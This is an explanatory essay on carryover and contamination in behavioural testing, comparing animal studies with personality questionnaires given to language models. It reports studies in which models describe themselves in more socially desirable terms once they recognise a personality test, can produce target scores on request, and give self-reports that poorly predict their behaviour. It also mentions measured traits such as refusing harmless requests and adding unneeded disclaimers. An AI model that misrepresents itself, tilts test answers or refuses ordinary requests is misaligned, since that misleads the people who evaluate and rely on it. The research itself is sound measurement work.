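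With a longer wait between tests, more of the change in behavior may come from growth or season. Schabacker and Knörnschild add that keeping wild animals captive through long intervals can be unethical. Some effects also last longer than any practical rest period. Bell notes that an animal can learn about a predator from a single encounter, and that the effect of winning a fight can last for weeks.

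A researcher could instead give each animal every test several times in different orders, so that carryover averages out. Bell warns that this makes individual animals' scores more variable and gives the animals more chances to habituate. Alternate forms would limit habituation but require several versions of every test.

Using separate animals for each test removes carryover between tests. This works well for comparing the averages of two strains, particularly since earlier tests changed some scores in experiments on mice. But it requires more animals than a battery of tests and doesn't measure several traits in each animal.

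Tests of whole colonies can reduce carryover by using different individuals each time. In *Species-specific behavioural responses to environmental variation as a potential species coexistence mechanism*, the researchers assessed ant colonies by collecting 15 ants from the nest entrance for almost every test. They ran only one type of test a day, always in the same order, and released the ants afterwards. A colony could therefore have scores for both exploration and aggression even though different ants had probably taken the two tests. Some ants may have been caught more than once, and a disturbance at the nest could affect the whole colony, but much less experience would carry over than if the same 15 ants had taken every test.

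For animals that do not live in colonies, a small separate group can still serve as a check. A researcher with 60 fish could put 40 through both tests, predator first, and give the other 20 only the rival test, on the same day and after the same handling. The 20 can't show whether boldness and aggression are correlated, but if their aggression scores have the same average and spread as those of the other 40, the predator test probably did not have a large effect on aggression. Twenty fish are far too few to detect a change as small as the one in the fish example, where carryover raised the variance of the aggression scores from 1 to 1.25 without changing their average.

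## Language models that have already met the test items

The 20 fish that took only the rival test had aggression scores that no earlier test could have changed. Researchers who give personality questionnaires to language models seldom have such a comparison group. A language model learns to produce text from a vast collection of existing text, called its training data. The best-known questionnaires have been in print and online for so long that every available model's training data may include them.

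One of these is the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), which uses 44 short descriptions to measure openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) shows how researchers give it to a model. They tell the model that some characteristics may or may not apply to it, present items such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and ask it to rate its agreement with a number.

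A program then applies the scoring key. On a scale from 1 to 5, strong agreement with "is talkative" scores 5 for extraversion, while strong agreement with "is reserved" scores 1 because that item is reverse-scored. The trait score is usually the average of its item scores. A model's answers can vary between runs, so researchers repeat the questions. For example, *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) gave each model five questionnaires at least three times.

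Test items get into training data partly because psychologists publish them, often with the scoring keys, for others to use. Studies of language models also reprint them, as *R.U.Psycho?* does in its appendix. Other texts discuss the tests and explain, for instance, that talkative people score high on extraversion. Researchers call the presence of any of this material in training data "contamination". Developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so researchers must look for signs of contamination in the models' answers.

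### Three measures of contamination

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, made the first systematic attempt to measure this contamination. They tested 21 models on four inventories: the BFI-44, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They ran every task three times and averaged the results.

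Two tasks measured item memorisation. In the first, the model received only the name of an inventory and the number of an item, and had to write out the item. Software then scored how similar the answer was in meaning to the original, with 1 being a perfect match. In the second, the model saw an item with its most informative word, such as "reserved", removed, and had to supply that word. The score was the share of words it got right.

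Two more tasks tested the model's knowledge of how the items are scored. In the first, the model named the trait that each item measures, and the researchers graded its answers with F1, a score that reaches 1 when there are no missed or mistaken matches. In the second, the model stated how many points each possible answer earns, including for reverse-scored items, and the researchers calculated its average error in points.

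Finally, they tested whether a model could hit a target score. They gave it an item, the trait and a target, which was the lowest, middle or highest score on the scale, and told it to choose the answer that would produce that score. They again measured the average error in points.

| Inventory | Similarity of recalled items | Missing words supplied | Matching items to traits (F1) | Error in scoring answers | Error in hitting a target |
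|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 (0.32) | 34% (16%) | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 (0.41) | 57% (41%) | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| MFQ | 0.17 (0.30) | 35% (25%) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| SD-3 | 0.24 (0.19) | 31% (18%) | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

The figures are averages across the 21 models. The brackets in the similarity column show how closely a short definition of the trait resembles the item. The brackets in the next column show the success rate at the 10th percentile of the models, because no available model is certain to be uncontaminated.

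The recall results are weaker than the paper's conclusion of "strong contamination" suggests. Across the four inventories, the models' attempts to write out an item were about as close to the original as a general definition of the trait was (similarity scores of 0.31 and 0.32). GPT-5 is the clearest exception, as it scored 0.67 on the BFI-44 and supplied 84% of the missing words. When another model graded the recalled BFI-44 items from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar), GPT-5 averaged 5.7, while 17 of the other 20 models averaged about 2 or less.

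A model that fails to recall an item may still have seen it without learning its number. The models are also hard to compare because the similarity scores exclude refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest similarity in the study, 0.95 on the MFQ, but it refused about 97% of those requests, so the score is based on about three answers in 96 attempts.

Larger models generally supplied more of the missing words. Across all four inventories, GPT-5-nano got 34% right, GPT-5-mini 54% and GPT-5 79%. However, a reader who had never seen an inventory could guess some of the words from the rest of the sentence. This may be easier in the PVQ-40, where even models near the bottom of the group got 41% right, so its high average is not clear evidence that models have seen it more often than the BFI-44.

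The models matched items to traits with an average F1 of 0.94, when random guessing would give about 0.2 on the BFI-44, but this may show reading ability more than memory. An item such as "is talkative" practically names its trait. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, used software that only compares the meanings of texts, and it matched 77–81% of published items to the right definition without a scoring key.

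Knowing the points is better evidence that a model is familiar with the scoring, although it could also work out many of them from the item. The average error was 0.44, and GPT-5's was only 0.01. Random guessing on a five-point scale would give an error of 1.60. Llama 3.1 405B did worse, with an error of 2.29. Reversing every five-point scale would give an error of 2.4, so Llama may have reversed the scale rather than lacked any knowledge of the test.

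Less famous questionnaires seem harder for models to recall. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as substitutes for survey respondents, tested recall of workplace questionnaires. The researchers asked for items by number, and also showed models one item and asked for the next. In both cases, 22 of the 37 models produced no close match to any item. The researchers could not rule out that models had seen the same content in other words.

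### Producing a score on request

In the target task, the average error was 0.45 points, compared with 1.73 for random choices on a five-point scale. GPT-5 made no errors on the BFI-44. Han and colleagues conclude that models can adjust their answers strategically, but the prompt includes the trait, the target and a reminder to allow for reverse scoring. If the target is 5 for extraversion and the item is "is talkative", anyone who understands the words can choose the right answer without having seen the inventory.

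The task measures what a model can do when instructed, not what it does unprompted. A job applicant may be able to answer a form as an extremely tidy person would, yet still answer it honestly. Repeating the task with newly written items would help show how much of the ability depends on memory. If models hit the targets equally well with the new items, general language skill would be enough to do the task.

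Researchers would need a different experiment to find out whether contamination changes ordinary answers. They could train one copy of a model further on text that includes an inventory and its scoring key, train a second copy on similar text without them, and then give both copies the inventory with no target score. This would resemble holding a random half of newly caught birds in captivity and releasing the rest. Han and colleagues leave the effect of contamination on test results to future work.

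### How far the comparison with animals holds

A model with the BFI-44 in its training data resembles a great tit that has been in captivity before, because the test is not new to either. Prior exposure also varies among both birds and models. GPT-4.1-nano filled in 16% of the missing BFI-44 words, and GPT-5 filled in more than five times as many. The great tit researchers could look up how long each bird had spent in captivity, but someone testing a commercial model usually can't find out how often a questionnaire appeared in its training data.

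As with the birds, repeating the test does not remove the effect of unequal prior exposure. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that models are generally more reliable on personality tests than on questions about political opinions. Familiarity with the items could be one reason, so a highly consistent score is not evidence that the test was new to the model.

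Training differs from habituation because it can teach a model an answer it would not otherwise have given, whereas habituation only weakens a response the animal already had. If the training data describe good assistants as calm and agreeable, the model may learn to describe itself that way, but other text could push its answers in another direction. The model is more like the mice that revisited the plus maze than a habituated bird, because the mice may have learned the layout and used it.

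Unlike a habituated animal, which partly recovers with rest, a model stays the same between tests, and only further training changes what it has learned. This makes models easier to retest than birds in one respect, because a model normally starts a new conversation in the same state as before.

### Whether knowing an item biases the answer

A model could memorise an item without giving a biased answer to it. The scoring key counts agreement with "is talkative" towards extraversion, but it doesn't specify whether to agree. Bias could arise if the training data also contain typical answers, or if the model answers differently when it recognises a personality test.

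There is evidence that recognizing a test affects a model's answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, showed models five random questions from a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey, it described itself in more socially desirable terms, such as less neurotic, even if they asked only one question.

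The researchers also paraphrased the items to check whether the models were relying on memorised wording. The bias was about as large as before, so it did not require the exact wording, although the models may have recognised the paraphrases as a personality test too.

Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 to make them harder to recognise and the trait less obvious, then gave both versions to eight open models. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". They measured how much of the variation in a model's item scores depended on which trait the item belonged to. On the BFI-44, this share fell from 0.49 with the original items to 0.24 with the rewritten ones, with a drop in all eight models. The share would be about 0.09 if the items had no connection with the traits. On the PVQ-40, it fell from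 0.53 to 0.43, a less certain result (p = 0.078).

The models gave less similar answers to extraversion items when the items were not obviously about extraversion. Rewriting the items changed both their wording and how clearly they indicated the trait, so the difference could come from memory of the original wording or from ordinary reading. Salecha and colleagues changed the wording but kept the meaning close, and the bias remained. The two experiments used different models and measured different outcomes, but together they suggest that recognising what an item measures matters more than remembering its exact words.

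A model's later training also affects its answers. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025; a different Han) compared six base models, which had only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic. Both versions in each pair had the same initial training data, so exposure to the items at that stage can't fully explain the difference, though later training may have affected how the models used what they had learned.

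### What a reworded item can show

A model may score differently on old and new items even if it hadn't memorised the old ones, because rewriting an item can change its meaning. For example, someone can be talkative without outlasting everyone else in a conversation. The rewritten item describes more extreme behaviour, so an honest person might give it a lower score.

Giving both versions to people helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a model averages 4.5 on the published extraversion items and 3.9 on the new ones, while people average 3.6 and 3.2. The new items are harder to agree with, which accounts for 0.4 of the model's 0.6-point drop if wording affects both groups equally. The other 0.2 might come from contamination, or from the new items making the trait less obvious. To separate these two causes, the researcher would need another set of new items that make the trait as obvious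 as the originals do.

Equal scores on published and new items would not show that a model is uncontaminated, because a model that has learned to give agreeable answers to published items may also give them to new ones. Habituation carries over to similar objects in much the same way.

*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) turned test items into sentences with a blank for a word of degree or frequency. It left the description of the behaviour unchanged because larger changes might alter the item's meaning, but this also leaves the item easy for a model to recognise. Alternate forms of animal tests involve the same compromise between preserving what the test measures and making it harder to recognise.

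### New items and behaviour in tasks

Another approach is to write new questions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) presents 300 items written about language model behavior, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The answers formed five reliable traits, none of which correlated clearly with the BFI-44 traits.

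To check the scores against behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were reliable enough to have revealed correlations of at least 0.55. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14.

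The models cannot have memorised these items before the study, yet their answers were poor predictors of their behaviour. So contamination is only one possible reason when a published questionnaire fails to predict behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* reported such a failure in 12 models, using tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and readiness to give way to a user's opinion. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people, where chance would give 50%.

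Big Five items may also be too general to predict specific behaviour. In people, broad traits seldom correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models both Big Five items and questions about the exact behaviour in each task. On three of the four tasks, the best Big Five correlations were 0.06 to 0.07, while those for the specific questions averaged 0.40. However, the specific questions and the task were in the same conversation, so the models could draw on their earlier answers. In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for some tasks.

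Song and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with the probability that each model would give various replies to real users' questions. Two versions of the Big Five Inventory ranked a model's traits similarly, with an average correlation of 0.77, but the BFI-44 and the reply probabilities correlated at only 0.26. People's questionnaire scores helped predict which replies they identified with, so the low correlation for models is unlikely to be simply because the questionnaires and the replies are unrelated.

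Turning published items into realistic situations can reveal a similar gap, but it also changes what is being measured. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reworded statements about a person's own habits as statements about the advice a model would give, then turned these into 2,262 scenarios. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap holiday and hasn't checked their savings. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive choice in more than half of the scenarios used for this comparison.

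The self-ratings used the reworded statements, so the mismatch can be explained without assuming that the models remembered the original wording. But the rating scale and the share of impulsive recommendations measure different things, so scoring below the middle of one and above the middle of the other is not necessarily inconsistent. A cautious person can still advise a friend to take a holiday. Stronger evidence of a mismatch is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which of them would give more impulsive advice.

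*FATE-5* (2026), a paper on controlling the personality a model expresses, cites possible contamination as a reason to use several questionnaires and formats. This helps less if all the questionnaires are well known, because they may all be in a model's training data. New items avoid that problem only for a time. Contreras has published 100 of the new items with their scoring code, which lets other researchers check the work but also makes the items available as training data. Anyone who reuses them will need to know whether a model's training data predate their release.

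## Earlier answers that shape later ones in a conversation with a language model

A questionnaire written after a model's training is new to the model at first, but it can become familiar during the test. If the researcher gives all the items in one conversation, the model can read the nine earlier questions and its own answers when it reaches the tenth.

### Three ways to give a questionnaire

A researcher can present the items:

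- in separate conversations, each with one item
- in a single prompt that lists all the items or a batch of them
- in a running conversation, one item at a time, with the earlier questions and answers still visible

Asking each item in a separate conversation prevents carryover between items, much as using a different animal for each test does. If all the items are in one prompt, the model can read the last item before it answers the first, so later items can affect earlier answers as well as the reverse. Asking the items one at a time in the same conversation is most like giving one animal a battery of tests, because only earlier items and answers can affect the next answer.

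Earlier answers shape later ones because a model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on all the text it has received so far, including everything both sides have written in the conversation. Suppose a model has strongly agreed that it "is talkative" and the next item is "is outgoing, sociable". If that item comes in the same conversation rather than a separate one, the model's input also includes a record of a respondent who claims to be talkative, and in ordinary human writing such a person usually claims to be sociable too. The model may also continue a pattern unrelated to the trait, such as a long row of 4s. Researchers call this use of earlier examples in-context learning.

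A language model's earlier answers affect later ones only through the text of the conversation. They don't change the numbers that the model learned in training, so they have no effect on a new conversation. A mouse, by contrast, still carries the effects of an earlier test when it is moved to a new setting.

### More items in one prompt

In experiments from 2023, Salecha and colleagues found that language models' scores on a 100-item Big Five questionnaire depended on how many items each prompt contained. They split the questionnaire into batches, started a new conversation for each batch, and varied the batch size from 1 to 20 items. With 20 items per prompt instead of one, GPT-4's scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose by 0.73 to 0.96 points on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change was 1.20 standard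 deviations of human scores. Going from 1 to 10 items changed Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and Llama 2's by 0.18.

The extra items may have revealed that the questions belonged to a personality test, or the answers within a batch may have influenced each other. When the researchers named the survey and asked GPT-4 one item at a time, its answers shifted about as much as when it was asked five items together, so recognition alone can produce a shift of that size. A growing tendency to agree with everything can't explain the whole shift, because GPT-4's answers still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.54 standard deviations, when every item was reverse-scored.

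*Social Desirability Bias in Large Language Models Completing Health Screening Questionnaires* (O'Malley, 2026) found a similar shift in GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o1-mini. Each model answered the items of four health questionnaires separately in 100 trials and as full questionnaires in another 100. With the full questionnaires, average depression and anxiety scores were up to 11.9 points lower, and the answers about drinking and lifestyle described healthier habits. This comparison also changes two things at once, because in a full questionnaire the model sees both the other items and its answers to them.

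### Tests with and without a history

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, compared separate conversations with running ones by giving seven models a 120-item Big Five inventory three times in each format. They first kept the test the same across the three runs, then varied one feature at a time: the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), the wording or order of the answer options, the instructions, or the wording of the items.

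They used four measures of consistency. The agreement rate is the share of items that received the same score in all three runs, and the distance is the average difference in points between two runs' scores on the same item. Trajectory consistency measures how closely the three sequences of 120 scores rise and fall together. OCEAN consistency, named for the initials of the five traits, makes the same comparison for the trait scores.

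To calculate trajectory consistency, the researchers smooth each sequence, rescale it to a common average and spread, and fit a curve with an uncertainty band around it. At each item, they divide the width shared by all three bands by the total width the bands cover. If the bands at one item ran from 0 to 2, from 0.5 to 2.5 and from 1 to 3, the shared width would be 1 and the total width 3, giving a ratio of 0.33. Trajectory consistency is the average of this ratio across the questionnaire. Because of the rescaling, a run with every score one point higher would count as perfectly consistent with the others. Consistency repeatability is similarly unaffected by a shared shift.

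The table averages the published percentages over the five varied features.

| Model | Agreement rate, separate conversations | Agreement rate, running conversation | OCEAN consistency, separate conversations | OCEAN consistency, running conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32 | 56 | 66 | 81 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 58 | 78 | 79 | 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58 | 68 | 81 | 78 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35 | 49 | 78 | 68 |
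| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 33 | 80 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46 | 73 | 76 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52 | 54 | 84 | 87 |

Sandhan and colleagues conclude that history generally makes models more consistent. With history, the agreement rate rose in six of the seven models, but OCEAN consistency rose in only four. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the same answer more often with history, but its trait profiles matched less closely. One possible reason is that the rescaling magnifies small differences between runs when a model's five trait scores are close together.

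History also changed the answers themselves, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo. Three models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B) gave the same 120 answers every time when nothing varied, both with and without history. A model can therefore be perfectly consistent in each of two different profiles, so consistency can't show which profile describes it better.

### A stable trait or a copied answer

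A model that answers consistently when it can see its earlier answers may have a stable trait, or it may be matching what it has already written. Sandhan and colleagues tested how much models relied on their earlier answers by changing all of them in the conversation to C, the middle option, which the models normally chose for only two or three of the 120 items. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B then chose C throughout, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items.

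The researchers infer that the GPT models answer partly from an intrinsic personality. The models' other 85 to 90 answers show that the content of the items still mattered, but a model could respond to that content without having a distinctive trait, by giving the answer that people most often give or that its developers trained assistants to give. The false history, an unbroken row of Cs, was also a much stronger pattern than a model's normal answers, so the test shows that models can copy earlier answers but not how much they do so in an ordinary questionnaire.

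In one role-playing test, the extra consistency came with only a small gain in accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters whose personalities people had already rated. When earlier answers stayed in the conversation, the agreement rate rose from about 35% to 51% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 48% for GPT-4-Turbo. The average error against the human ratings changed much less, falling from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers had an error of 8.21. Some of the added consistency therefore probably came from the models matching their own earlier answers rather than the characters' personalities.

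When a model copies its earlier answers, a test can become less reliable even though the answers within each conversation become more consistent. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 2 or 4 to each of ten items about one trait. If each item is asked in a separate conversation, the chance variation largely cancels out, and the ten-item average has a standard deviation of 0.32. If all ten items are asked in one conversation, and the model picks its first answer at random and then repeats it nine times, its answers agree perfectly. But the average is then equally likely to be 2 or 4, so its standard deviation across conversations is 1.

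### Question order and model size

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave open models the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad one item at a time, with many different wordings, and measured how much the answers to each item varied between runs. Conversation history reduced this variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and increased it in the 19 smaller ones.

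The difference is more likely to come from the earlier items and answers visible in the conversation than from recognition of the test, because the researchers told every model at the start that it was taking part in a psychological evaluation, even in conversations with only one item. In a small model, one odd answer caused by unusual wording may influence every later answer. A large model may be better at using the general pattern of its earlier answers to respond to an item whose wording is unclear. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

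The result for large models also rests on little evidence. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, but a Wilcoxon test on four models can't produce a value below 0.125, so the test must have used more data points than that, probably the individual questions. The result therefore supports a claim about those four models, and much less about large models in general. *Personality at Scale* (Tosato, Lemay and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper, found that conversation history raised variability, except in large models that received one question at a time. The format of the test may therefore matter as much as the model's size.

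Question order can affect a model's answers only if the model can see more than one question. When Tosato and colleagues shuffled the items into 250 random orders and kept the conversation history, the standard deviation of answers to individual items exceeded 0.3 points, even in models with over 400 billion parameters. They set the temperature to zero to keep random variation low.

Salecha and colleagues, by contrast, found that item order had little effect. Both results can be right, because Salecha and colleagues compared trait averages. If a new order raises the score on one extraversion item by a point and lowers another by a point, the average stays the same. The effect of order also varied by model. In the *CAPE* experiments, the two GPT models had similar trait profiles whether the items were in random order, grouped by trait or rotated through the five traits. The profiles of Gemini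 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B changed considerably, especially when the researchers grouped the items by trait. Grouping puts similar items next to each other, so an answer copied from one item to the next affects the whole trait score.

### The order of the answer options

Asking each question in a separate conversation removes the effect of question order, but not the effect of the order in which the answer options are listed. *R.U.Psycho?* tested this with the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, numbered from 0 for no symptom to 3 for a severe one. The researchers put each question in its own prompt. They kept the normal order of options in one version, and in the other they reversed and renumbered the options so that 3 meant no symptom. They then converted the answers from both versions to the same scale.

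The depression scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B fell significantly with the reversed list, enough to move them into a milder category. Qwen 2.5 72B's score rose slightly. GPT-4o mini and Llama may have favoured options near the end of the list, which would raise their scores in the normal version and lower them in the reversed one. They may instead have favoured high numbers, which would have the same effect because the researchers changed the numbering along with the order. Reversing the list while keeping each option's number the same would separate the two explanations.

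Shuffling the questions but always listing "strongly agree" first controls for question order but not for option order. In the *CAPE* experiments, GPT-4-Turbo got the same score under three different option orders on 45% of items when they were asked in separate conversations and on 91% when they were asked in a running one. The conversation history seems to have made the model's choices more consistent, but the result doesn't show whether those choices were right.

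### A situation described before the test

A description of a situation can also come before a questionnaire. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models the 60-item NEO Five-Factor Inventory, described one of 12 situations to them, and then gave them the inventory again. Six of the situations were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage or losing a job. The researchers presented the items one at a time and randomised the order of the answer options.

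The maximum score for each trait was 60. After a description of divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points after a description of a new relationship or marriage. The effect on Claude Sonnet 4 is unclear. The paper's text reports that its neuroticism rose by over 14 points after divorce, but a table of average effects gives 0.07 for the same event.

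These changes are large, but the researchers told the models to take the situation into account. A model that then describes itself as anxious after a divorce is following its instructions, so the result shows more about how well models adapt to a described situation than about how easily their traits drift. Yu and colleagues also kept a conversation history in which older exchanges had less influence, so earlier answers may also have contributed to the changes. Giving the inventory twice with a dull description in between, such as one of the colour of a wall, would show how much the scores change without a meaningful event.

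The software around a model can also affect how much its scores change. In this experiment, AutoGen, a framework that turns models into agents, ran on GPT-4o-mini. Its conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, while GPT-4o-mini on its own typically lost about 2. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from how AutoGen instructs it and passes text to it.

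### Newer models

The models in *CAPE* date from 2024 or earlier, so their individual scores are a poor guide to current models. *Persistent Instability* includes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only in a test of whether reasoning before answering makes models more consistent. Their answers varied more when they reasoned first.

*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by having them play patients and fill in a questionnaire about their symptoms. Over 50 separate conversations, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 2–4% of the mean in five of the six models. In 30% of the combinations of item and test condition, the model gave the same score all 50 times. But when researchers added nine exchanges of neutral conversation, four of the five models tested gave higher symptom scores as the conversation went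 on. Scores can therefore agree closely across separate conversations and still change within a longer one.

A questionnaire may also miss a change in how a model behaves. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with strong, moderate or weak versions of a trait. Between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, the models' self-ratings changed by an average of 0.20 points or less, while observers' ratings of the trait in the strong characters fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the researchers had written the instructions.

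### Restarting and comparing

A researcher can test whether question A changes a language model's answer to question B by returning to the same starting text as often as necessary and asking B with or without A before it. Each comparison then starts from an identical state. This isn't possible with animals, even in a Latin square design, because a researcher can't measure the same fish's next aggressive response both with and without a preceding predator test.

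*Stick to your Role!* (2024) used a version of this method. The researchers had a model play a character in a simulated conversation, then asked each questionnaire item separately after that same conversation. This let the conversation influence every answer while keeping the answers from influencing each other.

A short protocol for two questions, A and B, could run as follows:

1. Fix the model version, settings and instructions, and turn off any memory of past conversations.
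2. Ask B alone in 100 new conversations.
3. Ask an unrelated question and then B in another 100.
4. Ask A and then B in another 100, and let the model answer A itself.
5. Repeat step 4 with a fixed answer to A in the history, using 100 conversations for a low answer and 100 for a high one.
6. Swap A and B and repeat, because carryover may differ between the two directions.

The conversations for all the steps should run in random order, in case the service changes during the experiment. The results below are invented to show how to read the comparison.

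| What comes before B | Average answer to B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.2 |
| An unrelated question | 3.3 |
| A, with the model's own answer | 3.8 |
| A, with the answer fixed at 1 | 3.1 |
| A, with the answer fixed at 5 | 4.0 |

Any earlier exchange raises the average for B by 0.1 points, and asking A instead of the unrelated question raises it by another 0.5. The unrelated question is a control, like a group of animals that researchers handle but do not test. The last two rows contain the same question A, so the 0.9-point gap between them must come from the visible answer. If the two averages had been equal, the model would have been responding to the question and not to what it had said about itself.

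If the answers to B have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 100 conversations per condition give about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points. At a temperature of zero, repeated answers are often identical, so it is better to vary the wording of the questions than to repeat them.

The same comparison can show that a link between two measures is false. For example, the link between Kocielnik and colleagues' specific questions and some of their tasks disappeared in separate conversations. Detecting a false behavioural syndrome in animals takes far more effort.

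The BFI-44 has 1,892 ordered pairs of questions, so testing each pair in 100 conversations would take 189,200 conversations and still cover only histories of one question. A more practical check is to give the whole questionnaire in many random orders, compare the trait scores with those from separate conversations, and use the protocol only for items whose answers change.

### What a fresh start leaves out

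Restarting a conversation removes carryover, but the model keeps whatever it learned about the items in training. Restarting also doesn't create a new individual. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 took the BFI-44 20 times, and its extraversion score averaged 3.10 with a standard deviation of 0.37. The paper lists this beside human scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.90. The human figure measures variation between people, while GPT-5's measures variation between runs of one model. The 20 runs are like 20 tests of the same bird, and more runs would not add individuals.

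To calculate repeatability (R), a researcher has to treat the models as the individuals. The same paper also gives results for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, and the three models' averages and standard deviations imply an R of about 0.65 for extraversion but only 0.03 for neuroticism. R is low for neuroticism because the models differed so little from each other, with scores from 1.96 to 2.11, even though each model's scores were steady. Three models are far too few for a reliable estimate, and models from one developer may resemble each other because they share training data and methods.

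Whether to remove carryover depends on the research question. Bell's point that carryover can be worth studying applies here, since people often use models in long conversations. Someone choosing a model as a tutor may care less about its first answer than about how it responds after an hour with a frustrated student, and a fresh conversation would not show that.

Some products also save notes about a user and add them to later conversations. A conversation that looks new may begin with notes from last week, so carryover can last even though the model has not changed. To restart such a product from the same state, a researcher would have to save and restore its notes as well as the conversation.
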